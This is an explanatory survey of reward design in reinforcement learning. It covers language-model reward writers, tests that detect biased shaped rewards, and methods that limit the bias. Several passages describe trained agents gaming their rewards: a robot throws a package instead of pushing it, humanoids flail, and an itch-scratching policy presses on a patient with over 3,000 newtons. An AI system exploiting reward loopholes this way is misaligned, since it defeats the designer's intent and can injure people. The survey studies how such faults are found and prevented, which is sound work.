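Eureka prompts a language model to write several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and keeps the best. It then gives the model statistics about the parts of that reward and prompts it to write improved versions. The Reward Design Agent follows the same cycle but adds a model that can process video. This model divides the instruction into steps, scores how well the robot completes each one, and describes what went wrong. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of computing.

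Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test, such as whether an object reached its target. To measure how well the robot followed the instruction, they had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate videos, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: instruction score | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: instruction score | Humanoid tasks: success |
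|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

There were 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three runs of each. On the humanoid tasks, the systems had similar success rates but very different instruction scores.

In one humanoid task, the robot had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package to the target instead. The Reward Design Agent's first rewards also went wrong, leading the robot to lean its torso against the package. Within two rounds, the robot was succeeding every time with the agent's rewards, but its instruction score had started at only 0.30.

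The video model detected that the robot wasn't using its hands properly. The system then changed the reward function so that moving the package forward gave no reward unless both hands were touching it. After further revisions, the instruction score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric was right, but the experts' rewards failed to encode it. In this case, the success test itself was incomplete. It checked where the package ended up and not how it got there, so a reward that leads to throwing can satisfy it perfectly. Improving the search would only help the system find such rewards sooner, unless the system also received information about how the robot moved.

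In another humanoid task, the Reward Design Agent repeated the human error more directly. The robot had to catch a basketball and throw it into a basket, but the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues saw this problem consistently and suggest that rewards for early steps can conflict with rewards for later ones.

The instruction scores call for some caution because no human rated the videos. The system used one model's judgement of video to improve its rewards, and a second model from the same company then judged the results. If both models miss the same faults, the scores will be too high. Lee and colleagues also note in the published version that the new system had lower raw success than Eureka on some tasks, but they treat raw success as secondary to following the instructions.

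### Higher scores without better rewards

Results from different reward-writing systems are hard to compare because research groups test them on different tasks with different models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced a common test called BIRD. The paper compared six published systems, including Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. In a typical search, it wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, and the system trained an agent on each.

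REvolve, a system that keeps several groups of rewards and combines the best in each, did best overall. The other systems had similar results. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as showing the model the environment's source code, on nine tasks. Only four of the 30 clearly helped:

- showing the model its last four exchanges
- summarising the feedback
- judging rewards by task success
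- keeping the version of the agent that had earned the most reward during training.

Several of the other choices came from earlier studies that had reported benefits from them. A design choice can therefore help with one system or set of tasks and do little for others, just as a reward function can suit one learner but not another.

The researchers guarded against this when they built their own system. They tuned it on four tasks, then checked that it and a close variant still ranked first and second when they left out every task used during development.

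#### The search did not recover the human-written rewards

Each task came with a human-written reference reward, which the language model could not see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between this reference and the model's best reward in each round. EPIC distance ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated.

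On ten robot arm tasks, the average distance from the reference reward was about 0.2 for three of the four systems and 0.3 for the fourth, much less than for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10. The distance had almost no correlation with the agents' scores.

These results show that the search can find rewards that train better agents but differ from the one a person wrote for the task. This could happen because the search fits rewards to the learner, but some changes may have made the reward easier for any algorithm to learn from. The human-written rewards are also imperfect, so moving away from them isn't necessarily a mistake.

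#### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it moved naturally. For humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. With all nine, the robots flailed wildly, and both raters judged the movement unnatural.

This strange behaviour came partly from a loophole in the reward that people had written for the benchmark, not only from the learning algorithm. The researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both earned a similar amount of reference reward.

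In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Such forces are hard to see on video, which limits the Reward Design Agent's method. Human ratings of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on the robot arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. The researchers suspect that a video model will also struggle when people can't judge success by watching. The model rated some of their own clips even though the camera angle hid what mattered.

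The study was small, and both of its raters had worked on the project. They agreed well on whether the robot had completed the task (correlation 0.83) but less on whether it moved naturally (0.54). Their ratings of the humanoids are still convincing because almost all were the lowest possible.

### Whether automated search overfits to the learner

Like people, language models write reward functions that mistakenly reward a means to the goal over and over, and they also make errors of their own when they misread an interface. It is less clear whether their rewards are overfit to the learning algorithm, because none of the three studies trained a different algorithm on the finished rewards. Wang and colleagues used PPO throughout and caution that their conclusions may not apply to other algorithms. Lee and colleagues used only SAC. BIRD uses different algorithms for different sets of tasks,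 but keeps the algorithm and its settings fixed within each set.

There is good reason to expect some overfitting. The experts tried about four reward functions each and could change the algorithm as they went. A typical BIRD search tries 40 and keeps the one that works best with a single algorithm. The more reward functions a search compares in one learning context, the more likely it is that the best one scored highest because of that context or luck.

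Researchers could test this as Booth and colleagues tested the experts, by training other algorithms on every reward from a search and checking whether a rejected reward beats the winner. Training ten agents with each of three algorithms on each of 40 rewards would take 1,200 runs, 30 times as many as the search itself. Comparing only the winner and the runner-up would take 60 runs.

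## Tests that detect bias in a shaped reward

Most designers test a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes two ways it can mislead. The learning algorithm may fail and make a good reward look bad, or the training environment may never expose a bad reward's fault. For example, suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

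### Solving the environment exactly

In a small environment with known rules, a designer can compute the best policy under the shaped reward without training an agent. Booth and colleagues checked the experts' rewards in this way, using value iteration. This method keeps one number V(s) for each state and repeatedly applies the following update to every state:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [r′(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

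P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Once the computed values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum, and this result doesn't depend on exploration or the learning rate.

In the corridor with a goal in cell 5 and a bonus of 0.1 for each step forward, value iteration at γ = 0.99 gives cell 3 a value of 5.03. From cell 4, stepping into the goal returns 1.1, while stepping back returns 0.99 times the value of cell 3, or about 4.97. An agent following the best policy therefore turns back one step before the goal.

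A computer can do this calculation in seconds for small grids. In the 4 × 4 grid, Hungry Thirsty has 64 states and six actions, and each action has at most two possible outcomes because only thirst is random. One round of updates therefore adds up at most 768 terms. At γ = 0.99, each round reduces the largest error by at least 1%, so about 690 rounds reduce it a thousandfold. That comes to about 530,000 terms, or 1.2 million in the 6 × 6 grid. But each yes-or-no feature added to the state doubles the number of states, so 20 such features multiply it by about a million.

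The full test has four steps:

1. Find the best policy under the shaped reward, using the agent's own discount factor.
2. Run that policy and score it on the task metric.
3. Do the same with the task's own reward and compare the two scores.
4. Repeat this for every layout the agent might face.

Comparing scores works better than comparing actions, because two equally good policies can take different routes. The gap in scores also shows how serious the fault is. With the food six steps from the water, the reward [−1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1] leads to no meals in an episode long enough for about 68.

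Value iteration can miss a bias when policies tie under the shaped reward. In the boat race grid, completing laps and stepping back and forth earn the same reward, so value iteration might return the policy that completes laps. To catch the bias anyway, the designer can keep every action that ties for best and search the policies that use only those actions for the one with the lowest task score.

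The test covers only the environments that the designer solves. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a 3 × 3 grid. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent often slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. A designer who solved only the version without slips would conclude that the two rewards were equivalent.

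Value iteration also can't show whether an agent will learn the policy in the time available. The reward [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] passes in every Hungry Thirsty layout, yet Q-learning agents trained on it at the standard settings ate very little.

### Training in held-out learning contexts

To detect reward-function overfitting, a designer has to train agents in contexts that were not used for tuning. The designer sets aside some algorithms, settings and environments at the start and records every reward function tried during tuning. After tuning, the designer trains several agents on each recorded reward function in the held-out contexts and scores them on the task metric.

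Training time should vary too. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward, which puts the final agent in an untested context.

Kendall's τ measures how similarly the reward functions rank in two contexts. The table gives hypothetical results for four of these functions, in meals per episode.

| Reward function | Tuning context | Held-out context |
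|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 |
| B | 45 | 44 |
| C | 30 | 35 |
| D | 10 | 8 |

Four reward functions make six pairs. The contexts agree on four of them (A and D, B and C, B and D, C and D) and disagree on two (A and B, A and C), so:

τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

The designer would have chosen A. If the two contexts are equally likely, A averages 35 meals and B averages 44.5, so the designer has overfitted the reward.

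τ alone can be misleading, because a designer uses only the reward function at the top of the ranking. If the held-out order had been B, A, C, D, the contexts would have disagreed on only one pair and τ would have been 0.67, but A would still have been the wrong choice. With the order A, D, C, B, τ would have been 0 and A would have been the right one. The designer should therefore also report how far the chosen reward function falls behind the best one in the held-out contexts.

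Chance can also lower τ, as in Hungry Thirsty, so the designer needs to repeat the tuning context with new random seeds for comparison.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, scored reward functions over an unusually wide range of settings. They trained 540 agents per reward function, ten for each combination of three algorithms, six learning rates and three exploration rates. But the three algorithms, Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, are closely related, so a reward function that does well with all of them could still fail with PPO or A2C.

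Knox suggests plotting performance after each revision of the reward, with one line for the algorithm used in tuning and another for other algorithms. If the first line keeps rising while the second falls, the revisions are fitting the reward to one algorithm.

High agreement between contexts doesn't prove that a reward function is correct. For example, four reward functions that all keep the agent at the water could rank in the same order in every context. Including the task's own reward among the candidates helps reveal this shared flaw, if some agents can learn from that reward.

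### Comparing how a reward and a person rank trajectories

People find it hard to score a car journey but easy to say which of two journeys went better. A designer can add up the rewards for each journey and check whether the one people judged better has the higher total. These comparisons are central to eight sanity checks by Knox and colleagues.

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of acting, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
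| Preference order | The reward prefers a trajectory that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | An agent's bad behaviour earns more than the good alternative |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about, such as passenger comfort, doesn't affect the reward |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same damage under both collisions and repair costs |
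| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to help an agent learn |
| Incomplete description | The designer left out the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

Knox illustrates the check on preference order with a car that earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while a parked car gets 0, so the reward wrongly ranks the crash above staying parked. A penalty of 5 would correct the order, but a car that completed six stretches before crashing would still score higher than the parked one. The penalty has to exceed the most that a car could earn before a crash. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test ranked a crash above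 staying parked.

The risk check uses three outcomes. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. The reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability of success, p, satisfies:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so driving has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. A designer can compare this figure with human accident rates. Under every driving reward that Knox and colleagues tested, driving still had the higher expected return at crash rates far above those of drunk teenage drivers.

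To check for a loophole, the designer takes a recording of an agent's bad behaviour, corrects it with as few changes as possible, and compares the returns of the original and corrected versions. For an agent that stays at the water under the reward values [−1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1], the recorded behaviour earns more than doing the task, which confirms the loophole.

The designer should calculate these totals from the rewards the agent actually receives, because some training programs limit each reward to between −1 and 1. A collision penalty of 1,000,000 and an arrival reward of 1 would then have the same size, and the original rewards would pass checks that the limited rewards fail.

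#### A score for partial agreement

Muslimani and colleagues turned these comparisons into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same ones by their return, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

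A fourth option, added to the three driving outcomes above, is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the gamble had tied with parking under the reward, σ would have been 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

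Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in endless tasks if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of starting states. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, so two trajectories that start in different states can lose different amounts, which can reverse their order.

People can rank only a few trajectories, so it matters which ones they are given. Muslimani and colleagues generated varied trajectories by partly training agents on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, suggests including some bad trajectories. It classed 78% of human-written Hungry Thirsty rewards as misaligned on the worst trajectories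 but only 5% on the best. Untrained agents behave badly most of the time, so a reward that ranks poor attempts wrongly could slow their progress even if it ranks good ones correctly.

#### Whether the score helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, four times in each of three conditions. The participants always saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips. In two conditions, they also saw the coefficient for each reward function, and one of these conditions added a chart comparing the rankings.

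| Information shown | Share of better rewards chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and chart added | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also took 40% to 50% less time on average with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant.

These results probably overstate the benefit in practice. The expert's ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no mistakes. The recorded times also excluded the time spent ranking the trajectories.

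In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander from scratch. After every change, all participants saw the returns of the trajectories that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with the coefficient and 20% without it. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which means that one of the five participants without the coefficient designed a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four designed rewards that almost never worked. The coefficient plausibly helped, but a different result from one or two participants would have changed the size of the benefit considerably.

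The coefficient depends on how a reward ranks trajectories, not on how easily an agent can learn from it. In Hungry Thirsty, the rewards [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] rank all 200-step trajectories identically, so they get the same coefficient. Yet agents trained at the standard settings ate far more with the first.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A designer who has shaped a known task reward can compare the two reward functions directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because harmless shaping can change every number. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

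C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states picked at random, A is a random action, and E takes the average over them. To see why this removes shaping, put F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of R and write m for the average potential. The four terms become:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

They add up to zero for any potential. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

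D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward makes no difference. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposites.

The calculation is easy in Hungry Thirsty. The reward depends only on the agent's condition after a step, so the standard form is the reward minus its average. If the designer gives every state equal weight, ρ is the ordinary correlation between two lists of four numbers. The table shows how far several reward functions are from the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], and whether the best policy still does the task.

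| Reward function | EPIC distance | Food 3 steps from water | Food 6 steps from water |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] | 0 | Does the task | Does the task |
| [0, 0.7, 1, 1] | 0.32 | Does the task | Stays at the water |
| [0, 0, 0, 1] | 0.46 | Does the task | Does the task |

The last reward function is the furthest from the task metric but harmless. It rewards a meal only if thirst doesn't set in on the same step. The agent can't influence that, so the average reward for a meal is 0.9 and the best policy is unchanged. The reward [0, 0.7, 1, 1] is closer to the task metric, but it fails when the food is six steps away. EPIC gives it the same distance in both layouts because EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works.

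#### Taking the environment into account

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a family of distances that depend on the environment. The standard form in its main example replaces the reward for each outcome with the average reward for the action, so [0, 0, 0, 1] has a distance of 0 from the task metric. The paper proves that two rewards have a distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

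Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between the distance between two reward functions and the reward lost by following the wrong one was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. STARC's greater accuracy comes with less generality, because a distance calculated for one Hungry Thirsty layout doesn't apply to another.

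#### Blind spots

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from following the wrong reward, even in a new environment, is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between that reward and the right one. For the task metric in the 4 × 4 Hungry Thirsty grid, with γ = 0.99 and equal weight on every transition, the general formula gives a constant of about 28 million. No policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing unless the distance is below 0.000004. Distances in this grid are useful for comparing rewards, but they can't show that a reward is safe.

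EPIC's result also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for the maze used to test AIRL. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those from an expert, because neither often reached the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

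EPIC can also evaluate a learned reward on transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these transitions lie outside the data used to learn the reward, so its values for them can be inaccurate. A reward defined by a hand-written formula doesn't have this problem.

EPIC can also miss bias in tasks that the agent can end. It ignores constants added to the reward, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, so a survival bonus has a distance of 0 if the designer compares only ordinary steps, even when the bonus makes the agent avoid the goal. Adding a final state where every further step earns zero lets the comparison detect the bonus.

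In large environments, designers have to estimate distances between rewards from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm and estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for an unrelated reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the order was right, but each number meant little on its own.

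### Testing a reward with hand-made transitions

A designer can also test a reward function by giving it a single made-up step and checking the reward it returns. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this with a neural network that had learned to predict rewards in a grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network took images of the grid before and after each step as input.

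Michaud and colleagues first measured how strongly each pixel affected the output. The network relied mostly on the second image, although the true rule needs the first one to locate the goal. They suspected that it had learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They then made three images to test this:

| Invented step | Correct reward | Network's output |
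|---|---|---|
| The grid contains no goal | 0 | About 1 |
| The agent covers one of two goals | 1 | About 0 |
| The agent covers one of many goals | 1 | Negative |

The network had clearly learned the wrong rule, but agents trained on its rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, including in a new grid with two goals. In that grid, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues note that the learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would seek out that object.

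A wrong output shows how a reward might fail. To find out whether it will, the designer still has to solve an environment or train an agent.

The method works just as well for shaping rewards written by hand. In the corridor where a wall later blocked the way from cell 2 to cell 3, a designer could have tested an invented step in which the agent moves right and stays in cell 2. The stored table still gives the full bonus for that step, so the test would have revealed the fault before anyone built the wall.

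Comparing hypothetical loops can show whether a shaping reward comes from a potential. If it does, all loops with the same starting state and number of steps give the same discounted total. With the corridor's potential, stepping forward and back from cell 2 gives 0.006, as does standing still twice. With the one-sided bonus, the first loop gives 0.1 and the second gives 0. This difference shows that the bonus does not come from a potential, but as before, that is only a warning.

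### Which test detects which failure

The table matches the five tests to the three failures that can look alike.

| Test | Reward doesn't encode the task | Reward-function overfitting | Policy overfitting | Works in large environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Yes, in the layouts solved | No | No | No |
| Held-out training | Sometimes, through low scores everywhere | Yes | No | Yes, but expensive |
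| Ranking trajectories | Yes, if the examples include the fault | No | No | Yes |
| Distance between rewards | Gives a warning | No | No | Yes, with estimates |
| Hand-made transitions | Gives a warning | No | No | Yes |

Only held-out training detects reward-function overfitting, because the other four tests don't involve a learning algorithm. None of the five detects policy overfitting by itself, but an exact solution can help explain why a trained agent fails in a new environment. If the best policy under the reward does the task there, the failure comes from what the agent learned.

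In an environment too large to solve, ranking trajectories is the best test to start with, because it needs only a few recorded trajectories and the reward program. Designers can often also build a small version of the task and solve it exactly. Finding a fault in the small version is a good reason to change the reward, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe in the full task.

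## Methods that limit the bias

When a test reveals a fault in a shaped reward, the designer can rewrite the reward by hand or have a language model revise it. Other methods limit the damage automatically. Some make the shaping rewards cancel out or fade during training. Others choose the shaping based on its results in separate environments, prepare the agent for errors in the reward, stop optimising early, or use people's preferences to correct the reward.

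### Exploration bonuses that cancel out

In tasks with sparse rewards, designers often add intrinsic motivation, a bonus for behaviour that tends to be useful anywhere, such as visiting new places. Like any other shaping reward, the bonus can distract the agent. In a 2018 experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict kept watching a screen of random images. Although the bonus didn't depend on location, it was easiest to collect in front of the screen.

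The original theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover intrinsic motivation bonuses, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on its current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that can depend on the agent's whole training history. It also gives two methods for converting an existing bonus into this form, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) and Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). GRM is a wider family that includes PBIM and, as Forbes and colleagues prove, every other potential-based shaping reward.

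Their condition requires the discounted shaping rewards in an episode to add up to a total that the agent can't influence, so the program has to cancel every bonus before the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent earns 0.1 for each of its first ten steps, because each one reaches a new cell. These bonuses have a discounted total of 0.956. If the program cancels them all on the last step of a 100-step episode, it has to subtract 2.6, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes so late. In a 1,000-step episode, it would have to subtract about 21,900.

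The program can avoid such large deductions by cancelling each bonus sooner. If it waits ten steps, for example, it has to subtract only 0.111 to cancel a bonus of 0.1. It cancels any remaining bonuses when the episode ends.

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversions in two grid tasks, Cliff Walking and DoorKey. The conversions prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. Some GRM versions did better than both PBIM and the unconverted bonus. The conversions add almost no computation, since they only adjust the rewards. However, the proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. This excludes most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent's actions affect its future states.

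The guarantee covers the optimal policy, not what an agent learns in limited time. Although a penalty of 21,900 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, a neural network would struggle to learn a task reward of 1 alongside it. Subtracting each bonus soon after it is given avoids this problem, but gives the agent less time to benefit from the bonus.

### Fading the advice away

A designer may find it easier to write advice than a potential function. In a 20 × 20 grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, sensible advice would be to move right or down. A program could give the agent a reward of 1 for each such move, wherever the agent is in the grid.

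Even this good advice would have the same flaw as the one-sided bonus in the corridor if it were given as an ordinary reward, because the agent could collect that reward forever by alternating between right and left.

#### The flaw in an earlier method

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) as a way to use advice safely. The agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) from the advice while it learns the task, and receives the discounted change in this potential as a shaping reward. They claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if the potential starts at zero.

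Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this claim is false. The cancellation used in the proof for ordinary potentials explains why. Starting from time t, all the later terms cancel, which leaves:

Shaped value of action a = task value of action a − Φₜ(s, a)

This formula uses the current potential, not the initial one. By time t, the potential is no longer zero and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

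Suppose action A is worth 0.9 to the task and action B is worth 0.5, but bad advice favours B. DPBA learns the potential Φ from the negated advice, so Φ might be 0 for A and −1 for B. The shaped values are then 0.9 for A and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for B, and the agent chooses B.

The original experiments on dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) used only good advice, which can't reveal that the method can change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them with 50 runs in the 20 × 20 grid and 30 runs in Cart Pole. The agent using DPBA again learned faster than one without advice. They then derived a correction that restores the optimal policy, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

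#### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces this bias to zero. In the example above, if the advice adds w to the value of B, the agent prefers B while w is above 0.4 and A once it falls below 0.4. Bad advice can slow learning, but it eventually stops affecting the agent's choices. Behboudian and colleagues report that PIES sped up learning with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice.

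The designer has to decide how quickly to fade the advice. A slow learner loses the help before it can use it if the advice fades too soon, but training may end while the agent is still following bad advice if it fades too late. Forbes and colleagues similarly object that PIES protects the optimal policy by removing the shaping from part of training. The best schedule probably depends on the learning rate and how much the agent explores, so a designer who tunes it with one algorithm can overfit it to that algorithm, like any other part of the reward.

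A program can also adjust the weight of a bonus during training. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Chen and colleagues that raises the weight of an exploration bonus where exploration helps and lowers it elsewhere. It needs an extra network and more settings than PBIM or GRM, and it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

#### When the shaping changes during training

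Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training, including fading schedules, human feedback and learned potentials. His framework distinguishes a reward rule that changes over time from one that only gives different rewards in different states. For example, a bonus for getting closer to a goal varies as the agent moves, but the rule stays the same. Halving the bonus after 1,000 episodes would change the rule.

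Common parts of modern learning algorithms can undermine guarantees that hold for a fixed potential. One is the replay buffer, which stores past steps so the agent can keep learning from them. Suppose the program stored a step into cell 3 when that cell's potential was −0.2, then changed the potential to −0.5 before the agent stepped out. The first step adds 0.99 × (−0.2). After discounting, the second should subtract the same amount, but with the new potential it subtracts 0.99 × (−0.5). The agent therefore receives about 0.3 more reward than it would under a fixed potential.

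The program can prevent this within an episode by subtracting the value it added on arrival, even if the potential has since changed. This is harder with a replay buffer, which mixes steps from many different times. Bahrpeyma also identifies as an open question how fast a shaping reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

### Tuning the reward and the algorithm together

Booth and colleagues suggest tuning the reward together with the learning algorithm's settings. Their Hungry Thirsty results show why tuning them one at a time can fail. At a learning rate of 0.25, a designer would choose the reward function [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], which averages 38.3 meals per episode, over [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Lowering the learning rate to 0.05 then raises the chosen function's average to 43.7. The rejected function averages 49.0 at the lower rate, which the designer would discover only by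 trying both functions at both rates.

Dierkes and colleagues' results also favour joint tuning in the Humanoid task, but not with PPO in the Ant task.

Joint tuning can take a lot of compute. Testing every pairing of ten reward functions with ten versions of an algorithm means trying 100 combinations, while tuning one after the other means trying about 20. Each combination needs several training runs. Search algorithms can skip unpromising combinations, but they still have to train an agent for each one they try.

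Joint tuning doesn't make a reward work with other learning algorithms, so researchers comparing two algorithms need to repeat the search for each one with the same budget.

### Choosing the shaping on validation environments

In supervised learning, researchers usually guard against overfitting with a validation set, which contains examples used to choose between models but not to train them. Usaratniwart and colleagues apply this idea to shaping rewards. They train agents in one environment and choose the shaping by how well those agents perform in 25 others.

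The shaping reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the agent's state and action. Their method, GERS, finds the weights in four steps:

1. Train a PPO agent on the original reward for 30 million steps.
2. Use CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm, to generate 60 sets of weights. Make 60 copies of the agent and train each for 81,920 steps with a different set.
3. Score each agent on the original reward in the 25 validation environments, with four episodes in each.
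4. Keep the best agent as the starting point for the next round, and use all 60 scores to generate new weights.

The search runs for up to 100 rounds. It uses only the agents' scores in the validation environments, not the individual steps they take there. This would suit a client who is willing to report an agent's performance but not to share the underlying data.

Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four simulated control tasks. In the validation and test environments, two physical properties, such as the robot's mass and the floor's friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The table shows average scores over five trials in 100 test environments. Domain randomization, a standard alternative, trains the agent directly in varied environments. Here it used the original environment and the 25 validation environments.

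| Task | Original reward, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS did better than ordinary training on all four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No result could have been, because with only five trials per method, the lowest possible p-value in the study's test is 0.0079, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached 0.0079 on Inverted Pendulum and Hopper, meaning that all five of its trials beat all five ordinary ones on each task.

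A more serious problem is that the shaping may not have caused the improvement. GERS picks the best of 60 agents up to 100 times, and this selection could find agents that generalise well even if every agent trained on the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the same search with a fixed reward. Training new agents from scratch on the final shaped reward would also help, because the winning agent learned from a different reward in every round.

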